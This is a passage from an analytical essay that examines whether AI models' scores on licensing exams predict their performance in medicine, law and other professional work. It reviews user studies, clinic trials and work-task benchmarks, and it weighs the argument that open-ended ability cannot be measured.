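Another kind of change adds false information without altering the question. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) gave models USMLE-style questions along with misleading text, presented as background material from a search. In its worked examples, performance gets steadily worse as that text grows from one sentence to twenty. Hospital records also contain old diagnoses and copied mistakes, so this test is closer to medical practice than one with only accurate information.

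These experiments show that a multiple-choice score overstates what a model can do without answer options, but not that it overstates models' ability more than people's. Doctors would also score lower if they had to write their own answers, and a false note in a patient's file can mislead them too. Researchers would have to give doctors the same altered questions to see whether models' scores drop more.

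### When every strong system passes

A licensing exam has to separate people just above the pass mark from people just below it, so examiners aim its questions at that level. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 173 and 171 on two Japanese exam papers with pass marks of 93 and 99. Another model that scored 168 might be just as good, because the difference could be only two or three questions.

A near-perfect score limits how often a system is likely to get similar questions wrong. If it answers all 200 multiple-choice questions on a bar exam correctly, its true error rate on such questions is unlikely to be above 1.5%, because a system with that error rate would have only about a 5% chance of a perfect score. A 1.5% error rate would still mean 150 mistakes in 10,000 questions, and the limit applies only to questions of the same kind, answered under the same conditions.

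Low scores are still informative. When Gemma 4 31B gets half the questions on a reactor exam wrong, its user learns that it doesn't know the basic physics and can reject it for that job without further tests. Developers can also use an established exam to check whether further training has damaged a model. *Thomson* (2026), which describes continued training of large models, lists 608 multiple-choice bar exam questions among its tests.

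Scores by subject can also show a weakness that the total hides. In JFinBench, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on its lowest effort setting, scored between 93% and 100% on five of six recent Japanese financial exams and 72% on the sixth. On the highest setting, which lets it think longer, it scored only slightly better on that exam, at 73.7%. Shin's adapted model earned 87% of the civil-law points on the Japanese bar exam but only 49% in constitutional law, which depends more on reasoning from past cases.

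Exams with written answers still separate the strongest models from the rest. In GPBam, the second-best model scored 23 points higher than the third. Most of the 32 models scored below 33, so scores on that exam can still show whether a new model is better than the last one.

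## Whether AI systems' exam scores carry over to professional work

Researchers have compared doctors' exam scores with their patients' death rates, and lawyers' scores with judges' ratings. They have begun to run similar checks on AI systems, mostly in medicine. They test how a model that does well on written questions performs when a patient describes the problem, a doctor has to use the advice, or a client wants a finished piece of work.

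### Patients who ask a model for advice

The best-known experiment is by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, with options from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use one of three language models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home.

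On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. Many users left out symptoms that mattered, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. Users then often failed to include the right suggestion in their final answer, partly because the models had offered several and gave little help in choosing among them. By these figures, more was lost at the second point than at the first. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. When two people described much the same symptoms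 of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

Neither the models' scores on exam-style medical questions nor their conversations with simulated patients predicted how real users would do. The participants were pretending to be ill, though, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully and read the reply more carefully. The models are two years old, and the experiment doesn't show whether newer ones ask better questions.

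### The same case in different formats

A second line of research uses no real patients and varies only how researchers present the case to the model. A study in Nature Medicine reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. The study's prompts resembled an exam, requiring the model to choose one of four letters, rely only on the information given and ask no questions.

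In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that result came from the format. In their first study, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 63.6% on 17 new scenarios with exam-style prompts and 70.1% with messages written as a patient might write them. In one asthma case, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when they could answer in their own words, but in only four, six and none of 25, respectively, when they had to pick a letter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the case right every time in both formats.

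For their second study, they ran the original 60 cases through six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. This time natural conversation didn't help:

| How the model got the case | How it answered | Answers in the accepted range | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording without the exam instructions | Own words | 80.6% | – |
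| Rewritten as a patient's message | Own words | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The last column covers only four cases, and it makes the free-text answers look worse than they were. Each answer that counted as too low had told the patient to see a doctor the same day. Two of the six tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as graders. They had to convert that advice into one of the four letters, and they chose the one for care within 24 to 48 hours. In 60% of the free-text answers, the model also told the patient to seek more urgent care if something she could check turned out to be true. A doctor on the phone would do the same and wait for the reply, but a single-message test can't score that.

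An exam format can understate or overstate a model's ability, depending on the model and the case. The exam-style prompts did not consistently overstate the models' ability, even though scores on medical exams fell when researchers removed the answer options.

### Consultations marked by specialists

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 consultations at Stanford in which doctors wrote to specialists for advice about a patient. The cases were altered to protect the patients' identities. Panels of doctors, mostly specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases, from ordering a urine test to starting an antibiotic, and judged how much harm each mistake could cause. An automated grader then compared each AI model's written plan with the ratings.

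In the December 2025 version, 31 systems took the test. The worst gave advice with a severely harmful error in 22.2% of cases, and the best did so in about 9%. Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severe errors. A hypothetical system that only offered reassurance would have made 29 severe errors over the 100 cases. GPT-4o mini and o4-mini each made about 40, but in fewer patients. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other systems each made 12 to 15.

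Ten doctors took a 30-case version using reference books and the internet but no AI. The best model scored 9.7 points above them on a 100-point measure of safety, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points below them. However, the test favours complete lists, and a doctor who expects to see the patient next week may leave out follow-up advice that a specialist panel counts as missing.

One reason exam scores might not carry over is that omissions matter in professional work. A multiple-choice question usually asks for the single best next step and includes the right answer among the options. A consultation requires identifying everything that should be done, without a list to choose from. A model can select a blood test when it is listed as an option and still fail to order one when it isn't.

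In a 2026 version of the paper, Wu and colleagues had 101 practising doctors write plans for six cases each, two with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans. But many doctors barely used it, and those who did often left out good recommendations that the model had made. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4 did in those conversations. The untrained volunteers in Britain had the same trouble with the models' advice, so medical training only partly solves the problem.

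### Clinics in Kenya

Field trials come closest to the studies of doctors and their patients, and two of the largest took place in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care: A Real-World Study* (2025) describes one that covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. A tool based on GPT-4o checked clinicians' work inside the patient record system. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories than colleagues without it. History-taking is the skill that written exams have the most trouble testing.

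Patients reported slightly better results, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. That isn't surprising in primary care, where most people recover whatever the clinician does. The comparison between doctors' exam scores and patient deaths needed hundreds of thousands of hospital stays, even though those patients were much more likely to die.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports on a different study in sixteen Kenyan clinics. An AI system's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but in 7.8% of visits it included a harmful recommendation. Nearly half of the harmful recommendations were for unsuitable drugs, and about a third left out a serious possible diagnosis. Clinicians at least partly followed the harmful advice in 59% of those visits, or about 4.6% of all visits. A follow-up review found that no patient was harmed as a result.

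The two studies are more consistent than they seem. The Nairobi researchers also found no case in which the AI's advice had harmed a patient, but a harmful recommendation doesn't always harm the patient. Someone who gets the wrong antibiotic for a cold, for example, usually gets better anyway. The 59% is more worrying, because the usual argument for using a fallible system in a clinic is that a clinician will catch its mistakes.

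GPT-4o did well on medical exams. The Nairobi trial shows that a model with high exam scores can help in a clinic, but it doesn't show that the scores were the reason. Testing that would require comparing several systems with different exam scores in the same clinics, and each Kenyan study tested only one system.

### Whole pieces of work

For law and engineering, the available tests are mostly of finished work, judged by people who do it for a living. The largest is OpenAI's own. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their real work into tasks. The 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations and include legal documents, nursing notes and factory layouts. They take an expert about seven hours on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same field compared a model's work with a human professional's without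 being told which was which. (They could sometimes guess. Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name.)

Experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's, the highest share of any model. Results varied widely by occupation, from near parity in some to poor results for every model in others. The models also did worse on longer tasks. A second group of experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to the professional's and judged about 29% of it unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. They judged 23% better than the professional's, which shows how much experts disagree about what counts as good work.

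A score of this kind has a clearer practical meaning than an exam mark, because it can be turned into time saved. Suppose a professional tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task herself if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time as:

T = M + R + (1 − w)·H

The expected time per task is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the time the model takes, R the time to review its work, w the share of tasks on which the model wins, and H the time the professional needs to do the task alone. For GPT-5, these were about 4.5 minutes, 109 minutes, 0.39 and 404 minutes. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, an 11% saving. For GPT-4o, which won on 12.5% of tasks, it is about 464 minutes, longer than the professional would take alone. A licence is valuable partly because it lets clients skip the 109 minutes of checking,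 and a win rate of 39% doesn't justify skipping it.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test, using 240 finished projects bought from freelancers in fields including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers an average of 29 hours. AI agents, which are models that can use software and work through many steps without help, got the same briefs and files. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would have accepted each result as the commissioned work. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

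The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published less than eight months later, gives results for three newer models. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.) Most of these projects have little to do with the licensed professions, but some are in architecture, which is close to engineering, and freelance briefs are vaguer than exam questions.

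Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests AI systems on 122 long professional tasks from 55 industries, with results that can be checked. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. Gemini passed only four more tasks than GPT-6 Astra, too few to show which system is better.

Several of these models also appear in the exam results, so their scores can be put side by side:

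| Model | On exams | On work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 81% on neurology board questions | Won 12.5% in GDPval |
| GPT-5 | 84% on the same questions | Won 39.0% in GDPval |
| o3 | Three A+s on eight law school finals | Won 35.2% in GDPval |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% on multiple-choice MRI questions | 4.2% of freelance projects |
| GPT-5.5 | Seven grades of A-minus or better on eight law finals | 6.3% of freelance projects |
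| Claude Opus 5.5 | 171 of 175 points on Japan's 2026 bar exam, multiple choice | 43.4% in Agents' Last Exam |
| GPT-6 Astra | At least 93% on five of six Japanese financial exams, 72% on the sixth | 42.6% in Agents' Last Exam |

Every model in the table scored high on exams and much lower on work tasks, but the two percentages aren't comparable, since 50% in GDPval would mean equalling an experienced professional and 50% on an exam is usually a fail. Comparing the first two rows is more informative. GPT-4o and GPT-5 did about equally well on the neurology questions, but GPT-5 won about three times as often on work tasks. This shows that two models can nearly tie on an exam and differ widely on work tasks, but it doesn't measure how well exams predict work, because neurology is only a small part of what those tasks cover.

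### Exam scores and work scores across systems

As with people, the question for AI systems is whether those with higher exam scores do better on professional tasks. Very few studies have measured this. The 2025 version of Wu and colleagues' paper is the most useful. It compared 31 systems' results on the consultations with their results on five general or medical tests, including MedQA, a set of USMLE-style multiple-choice questions.

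The researchers scored the consultations in three ways. Safety measured how well a system avoided harm, with severe harm counting most. Completeness was the share of cases in which it recommended everything important. Restraint measured how well it avoided treatments and tests of doubtful value. Of the 15 possible correlations between the tests and these measures, only three were statistically significant:

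| Test | Measure of the consultations | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, very hard multiple-choice science questions | Safety | 0.61 |
| LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers | Safety | 0.64 |
| MedQA, medical exam questions | Restraint | 0.51 |

Scores on the medical exam did not significantly predict safety or completeness. Scores on a science exam with few questions about treating patients predicted safety better, as did a popularity vote.

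The correlation of 0.61 between systems' scores on the science questions and their safety is much higher than the 0.14 for doctors' exam scores and hospital deaths, or the 0.35 at most for lawyers' scores and judges' ratings. If two systems were one standard deviation apart on the science questions, the higher scorer would be safer about 71% of the time. But the comparison is unfair to doctors, because every system took the same 100 cases, marked in the same way, whereas doctors treat different patients, most of whom survive whatever the doctor does. The systems also ranged from small, cheap models to the strongest available, and none had been excluded for failing. If only systems that had passed some test were included, and their scores were two-thirds as spread out, the formula for range restriction would reduce the correlation to about 0.46.

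The MedQA result is also uncertain because the study covered only 31 systems. With that many, a correlation must be at least about 0.36 to be statistically significant, and higher when researchers test 15 correlations at once. The true correlation between medical exam scores and safety could be 0.3, as high as any found for doctors, and this study would probably have missed it. Even the 0.61 correlation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.79, assuming all 31 systems had scores on both tests. Many of the systems come from the same few companies, so there are fewer than 31 independent cases. Wu and colleagues left the correlations out of their 2026 version, which tests newer systems.

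Models' scores on different tests may also be correlated because of model size, meaning the number of adjustable values inside the model. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large collection of freely available models' results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for AI systems. The usual statistical methods produced one dominant factor behind the scores, much as NCBE found for bar exam candidates, but for the models it appeared to represent size. If larger models do better at everything, any two tests will be correlated even if they measure unrelated skills. Two tests that each had a correlation of 0.8 with size, and nothing else in common, would have a correlation of 0.64 with each other.

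Model size may explain some of the link between MedQA and restraint, since restraint was the only one of the three measures that Wu and colleagues could predict from size. Size is less likely to explain the link between the science questions and safety. A correlation that comes from size can still help someone choose between a small model and a large one, but not between two large ones, which is the choice a hospital would face.

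Kearns's method separates a model's size from its ability, and it predicted scores on tests not used to fit it better than an established method did. Those tests were also benchmarks, so the thesis shows that the method can predict benchmark scores, not performance in professional work.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) plots models' scores on ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to test general reasoning, against users' votes and scores on three practical tasks, including coding. It concludes that a model that does better on the puzzles isn't necessarily better at the rest. That conclusion rests on how the plots look, which doesn't settle how weak the link is. ARC also resembles professional work much less than a licensing exam does.

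Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 set-ups of mostly small and medium-sized models, chiefly from the Qwen and Llama families, on office tasks such as searching files and querying databases. He reports that rankings on standard benchmarks predicted the results poorly, and that newer models weren't always better than the ones they replaced. He cites a remark by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which is developing a new benchmark, so he has a reason to find fault with the old ones.

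Researchers seldom collect the data that would settle the matter. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. Only 16% used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty when comparing models. (Andrew Bean led both this review and the British experiment on medical advice.)

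### Why the gap exists and whether it is closing

One explanation is that exams leave out much of what the work requires. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues this for medicine. Medical benchmarks give the model a complete history that an expert has already put in order, and a set of answers to choose from. In a clinic, a frightened patient can explain only part of what is wrong, and the dangerous mistake is to end the consultation too early with a confident, plausible answer, which an exam with complete histories can't catch.

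GDPval supports this explanation with an experiment on GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. The model did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out what it needed to know. The bar exam tests only part of that skill, because its performance tasks give candidates the file and the legal sources and tell them what to write.

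The other explanation is that the models already have most of the ability but lack tools, information and skilled users. The British experiment fits this explanation, since the models named the right condition 94.9% of the time when given all the facts. So does the asthma case, where the same model went from never recommending emergency care to always recommending it when the researchers let it write a sentence. Doctors also ignored good suggestions from GPT-5.4, and a better model wasn't what they needed.

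On this view, the gap should shrink as companies build better software around the models, and it has been shrinking. The best result on the freelance projects rose more than sixfold in under eight months. In GDPval, a prompt that made GPT-5 check its own files raised its win rate by five percentage points. Wu and colleagues found in 2026 that several medical systems that search reference works before answering beat the strongest general models on the consultations.

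The newer models in the freelance tests ran on better supporting software, and the results don't show how much of the improvement came from that software. Progress on such tests may also overstate progress at work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect systems that score higher on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to be more useful. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so a system could score highly and still be unable to do anyone's whole job.

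The two explanations also overlap. Part of a doctor's job is to draw out information that patients omit, and until 2020 the USMLE tested this skill with actors playing patients. A doctor who diagnosed perfectly from typed summaries but missed two-thirds of her patients' illnesses in conversation would not be a good doctor, even if her patients described their symptoms poorly. Users' mistakes explain the result of the British experiment, but a model that advises the public has to be able to help people who make such mistakes.

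Researchers could tell the explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. If they repeated the British experiment with current models that have high exam scores instead of GPT-4o, and users still did no better than the control group, then better models would not be enough. If users did well once the software prompted them for missing symptoms and ended with one clear recommendation, the set-up would be mostly at fault. Researchers could run a similar test in a clinic by giving several models identical tools and assigning them to visits at random. With enough visits, that would also produce the first real correlation between AI systems' exam scores and the care patients receive.

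## What the exams' record shows about the argument that open-ended ability cannot be measured

The studies of doctors and lawyers bear on a dispute about AI. Some critics of AI testing hold that no fixed set of tests can measure an ability that ranges over an open-ended set of tasks. Set out in full, this unmeasurability argument has four premises:

1. A general ability ranges over an unlimited number of tasks.
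2. A fixed test contains a limited number of them.
3. Passing those tasks supports a claim about the others only if something links the two.
4. For a general AI system, nothing does.

If all four are true, no fixed test can show that an AI system has a general ability. Hardly anyone disputes that the tasks are unlimited and the test is finite. People disagree about what could link performance on the test to ability on the tasks. Licensing exams are useful here because states have relied on some such link for about a century.

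### Who holds which part

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, come closest to making the whole argument. Their title refers to a Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. He walks through rooms of carrots and of things that tickle, then opens a last door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues think researchers make the same mistake of claiming that a limited collection covers everything when they present a benchmark as a measure of general vision or language understanding, because benchmarks are "inherently specific, finite and contextual".

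Much of Raji and colleagues' evidence is about how researchers choose tasks. GLUE's creators, who were building a benchmark for general language understanding, asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals and dropped some because of copyright or awkward file formats. Raji and colleagues accept that success on the few remaining tasks shows a system can do those tasks, but see no reason to infer that it understands language in general. Choosing tasks more carefully would meet part of this complaint, but they also say that adding more tasks can't fix the problem.

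Their conclusion is still narrower than the one above. They set aside artificial general intelligence, accept benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, and recommend other methods for broader abilities, such as audits and studying a system's errors.

Later writers share their distrust of fixed task sets but think generality can be measured. Dhar and colleagues define it as a model's expected performance over a set of tasks that may be infinite:

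E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is the score of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability that each task comes up. They compare using a benchmark with a fixed task list to building a robot for handball and badminton and then finding that it can't play polo. Their definition links the tested tasks to the untested ones through Q, but only for someone who can specify Q.

François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that human intelligence tests can reward a program for its developers' work, because developers who know the tasks can solve them and write the solutions into the program. He therefore wants tests of generality to ignore knowledge that a system already has and to measure how well it acquires new skills. By that standard, a bar exam is the wrong kind of test for a general system, however many questions it has.

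Matthias Bethge, an AI researcher at the University of Tübingen, says in *How Do You Measure AI?* (Communications of the ACM) that static tests of predefined abilities don't capture the versatility of generative AI. His group is working on "infinity benchmarks", which would draw on a growing pool of test data. Such a pool can take in new kinds of task, but at any given time it is still a finite collection that somebody chose.

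*Position* (2025) calls for a theory of capability behind every AI evaluation. A researcher who infers a broad skill from a benchmark score is assuming something about how the skill produces the answers. The paper proposes that researchers state that assumption, which would let others check it.

### The reply from licensing

Lawyers, doctors and engineers also face tasks that nobody can list in advance, and states certify them partly with finite exams. If finite tests can't support any conclusion about open-ended ability, a client can learn nothing about her lawyer's ability from a bar exam pass, and few people believe that. So anyone who argues that open-ended ability can't be measured in AI has to accept the same conclusion about licensing exams, or explain what links people's exam results to their work but is missing for AI.

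The exams' record refutes the short version of the argument, which concludes that an ability can't be measured just because its tasks are unlimited and any test is finite. It doesn't refute the full version, because a critic can agree that something links a lawyer's exam answers to her later work but deny that anything similar exists for AI.

An exam score could indicate wider competence because of sampling, if the exam's tasks are a random draw from all the tasks. It could also do so because of a regularity in the test-takers, if those who can do certain tasks can nearly always do the others. These explanations need separate treatment because sampling works the same way for people and machines, while the regularity may not hold for both.

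### How far a random sample reaches

Suppose a system succeeds on 180 of 200 tasks that a tester drew at random from some pool. The usual 95% margin of error on its 90% success rate is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.042

That is about 4 percentage points either way, so the system would probably succeed on between 86% and 94% of the whole pool. As with the reliability of an exam, the size of the pool doesn't enter the formula. A small pool makes the margin narrower, by a factor of √((N − 200) / (N − 1)) when it holds N tasks:

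| Tasks in the pool | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 400 | ±2.9 |
| 1,000 | ±3.7 |
| 10,000 | ±4.1 |
| Unlimited | ±4.2 |

Going from a thousand tasks to infinitely many adds only half a point, so the unlimited number of tasks is not what makes general ability hard to measure.

The calculation requires a pool to draw tasks from, and an infinite pool can't give every task the same chance. Suppose the tasks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. If each had the same probability above zero, the probabilities would add up to more than 1, and if each had probability zero, they would add up to zero. Somebody therefore has to decide that some tasks are more likely than others. Specialists in human testing recognized this long ago. In 1977, Brennan and Kane advised defining the set of possible questions well enough "that we may reasonably consider drawing random samples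 from it", as quoted in a bibliography from Caveon, a test-security company.

The choice of task weights can matter much more than sampling error. A system that succeeds on 95% of drafting tasks and 50% of negotiations has an overall success rate of 90.5% if drafting makes up nine-tenths of the pool, but 72.5% if it makes up half. The 18-point gap is more than four times the margin of error, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce it.

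A survey of practitioners supplies rough weights for a profession, as NCBE's survey did for the bar exam. A general AI system has no profession to survey. Its developer could sample last month's user requests, which are a well-defined pool, but that pool would leave out the tasks people would hand over if they trusted the system more.

Few AI researchers sample tasks at random, even where they could. Of the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their tasks and 7.0% used only random sampling. In 38.2%, researchers took tasks from human exams and other existing sources. An existing exam can have features that suit people but make a model's score misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's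 AIME score wouldn't predict its performance with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

An average can also hide the failures that matter most. If a system makes a disastrous mistake on one task in 1,000, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no such task. Dhar and colleagues add that two systems with the same average can fail on different tasks, one on the hardest and the other on trivial ones, so they propose plotting each system's success rate against task difficulty. A client would rather have the system that fails on the hardest tasks, since she can recognize a hard case in advance and ask for help.

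In *The Role of Licensure Tests*, published in The Bar Examiner, Michael Kane writes that the results would "clearly" be valid if a board could watch each candidate handle a large, representative sample of a new lawyer's cases and judge the work accurately. Boards don't do this because cases take months, vary enormously and put real clients at risk. Supervising the candidate closely or simulating the case reduces the risk but makes the sample less like practice.

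Some of these obstacles are smaller for AI. A system can work through thousands of closed case files quickly without endangering anyone, and testers can run it on the same file twice. Experts would still have to judge the work, and closed files can't test how the system responds when a client changes her mind. But for any one profession, the sampling that Kane thought impractical for people may be more practical for AI.

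Linn argues in *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures* that defining a domain and generating questions from it isn't enough to make a test valid. The evidence also has to support the inference drawn from the score. A system's 90% success rate on closed files supports a claim about its performance on closed files, but sending it into a courtroom would require more evidence.

### If the exams predict practice

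Patients of higher-scoring doctors die slightly less often, and judges and supervisors rate higher-scoring lawyers slightly better. This suggests that finite tests can work. *Establishing the Validity of Licensing Examination Scores* counts links between scores and real-world outcomes among the most compelling evidence for a licensing exam. According to the article, exam developers may not set out to predict outcomes, but the knowledge they test should have some relationship to later performance.

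A doctor's licensing exam doesn't include the patients she treats ten years later. If her score is still correlated with whether they survive, something connects the tested cases with the untested ones, even if nobody knows what. The studies can't rule out that scores matter only because they get high scorers into better training posts. Unless that is the explanation, the record refutes the claim that a finite test can't show anything about open-ended work.

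The exams' record doesn't show that the same test works on AI systems, because a correlation describes the group in which researchers found it. Among adult native speakers of a language, vocabulary size is a fair guide to reasoning ability, but a dictionary contains all the words and can't reason. To find out whether exam scores indicate how well an AI system does the work, researchers have to compare AI systems with one another, and the few comparisons so far are too small to settle the question.

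### If they predict it only weakly

The same record can support a more sceptical conclusion, since the effects are small. The table shows how much a weak correlation between scores and quality of practice limits an exam's ability to screen out incompetent candidates. Its figures are for a case in which 10% of candidates would be incompetent in practice, the exam fails the lowest-scoring 20%, and scores and quality of practice both follow bell curves.

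| Correlation between score and practice | Incompetent candidates who fail | Incompetent people among those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.14, roughly that for doctors' scores and patients' deaths | 27% | 9.1% |
| 0.35, the highest for lawyers' scores and their ratings | 40% | 7.4% |

Even at a correlation of 0.35, most of the incompetent candidates pass. A client who learns that her lawyer passed the exam should lower her estimate of the risk that the lawyer is incompetent only from 10% to 7.4%. The true correlations are probably higher, because range restriction and noisy measures of practice lower the observed ones. The table would also understate the exam's value if knowledge matters mainly below some minimum. But nobody has shown that either correction is large enough to make a pass strong evidence of open-ended competence by itself.

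On this reading, licensing exams are too weak an example to answer the argument that open-ended ability cannot be measured, and the doubt about fixed tests applies to people as well as machines. It applies more to the exams than to the licences, because boards also rely on degrees and supervised work.

Defenders of the exams can answer with Kane's modest claim that a pass shows only that someone has knowledge and skills a lawyer can't do without. If so, a weak correlation with practice doesn't count against the exam. But this answer undermines the reply from licensing, because the exam is then no longer an example of a finite test that measures open-ended ability. It measures a fairly well-defined body of knowledge and leaves the open-ended part of the job untested.

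The modest claim does support one strong inference from failure. If nobody can practise law safely without knowing some contract law, someone who gets nearly every contracts question wrong isn't ready, however many kinds of case lawyers handle. No number of passes could prove in the same way that a candidate has everything else the work requires. So even if the argument that open-ended ability cannot be measured is right, a fixed test can still identify some people who lack it.

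This applies to AI systems too, as long as they need the knowledge. A model that can search legal databases while it works may not need to store the rules.

### What people bring to the exam

A third reading of the record is that exams work for people, to the extent they do, because of conditions that don't hold for AI systems. Human candidates develop in much the same way, spend years in school before the exam, can remember only a limited number of past questions, and often work under supervision afterwards.

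Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why shared development might matter. People misunderstand a concept in only a few, regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

To make this precise, they treat an interpretation f of a concept as a rule that marks each possible example right or wrong. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of all the interpretations that people might have. A smallest set of questions S is a keystone if:

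for every f in F_h, if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

Anyone who answers every question in S correctly must have understood the concept, so they will also get the untested examples right.

A legal rule with ten yes-or-no applications allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of answers. If students hold either the correct view or one of three common misconceptions, two well-chosen questions can be enough to identify those who understand the rule, and so to predict their other eight answers. If a test-taker could have any of the 1,024 patterns, two right answers would leave 256 possibilities open, and even nine would leave the tenth answer unknown. A few questions can therefore test people's understanding because F_h, the set of ways people understand or misunderstand a concept, is small. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams written for people are valid for language models if models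 misunderstand things in the same ways.

They tested this on seven models, the newest from early 2025, with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But when they had to use a concept they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the writing and editing tasks and misclassified more than a quarter of the examples, where guessing would misclassify half.

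Current models may do far better than those tested. The experiment also assumes that a person who can define a concept can apply it, which most teachers would doubt. Its more lasting contribution is the requirement that anyone who reads a model's exam score as they would a student's first show that the model's mistakes are as few and as regular as people's. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that this isn't required for predicting a model's score on similar questions. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another random sample from the same source.

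Schooling supplies evidence that the exam lacks, and Kane treats the degree and the exam as complementary. Teachers see a student over several years and can set projects that take months, but their standards vary. The exam has one standard and covers much less. Teachers have already judged the work of a person who takes the bar exam, while a model has no such history. Its developer may have run hundreds of other tests, but many of them are also fixed, so it is still unclear how well the model would do on tasks they don't cover.

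Memory is the difference critics mention most. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that human intelligence tests are not valid for machines, because the training data include similar tests and the material they are based on, and memorizing it all would be enough for a high score. Roig cites an experiment by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published before 5 September 2021 but couldn't solve any published later.

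The claim of "no validity" goes too far, because testers can write new questions, and some recent models have done about as well on new exam papers as on old ones. Memory may still distort scores even on new questions. A law student who knows an obscure exception to a rule has almost always learned the rule first, so an examiner can ask about the exception and infer that the student knows the rule. A model trained on most of the written law may not have learned the rule first.

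A licensing board can tolerate a weak exam if its licensees are supervised, since a senior colleague may catch what the exam missed. An AI system can be supervised too, but clinicians in one Kenyan study followed much of the harmful advice an AI system gave them. Lawyers have different gaps in their knowledge, so they often catch each other's mistakes in negotiations and in court. If they all rely on one model, the same gap appears in every office, and the lawyer on the other side may have it too. However, a developer who finds the gap can close it everywhere at once, which no bar association can do for its members.

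### Whether the same score means the same thing

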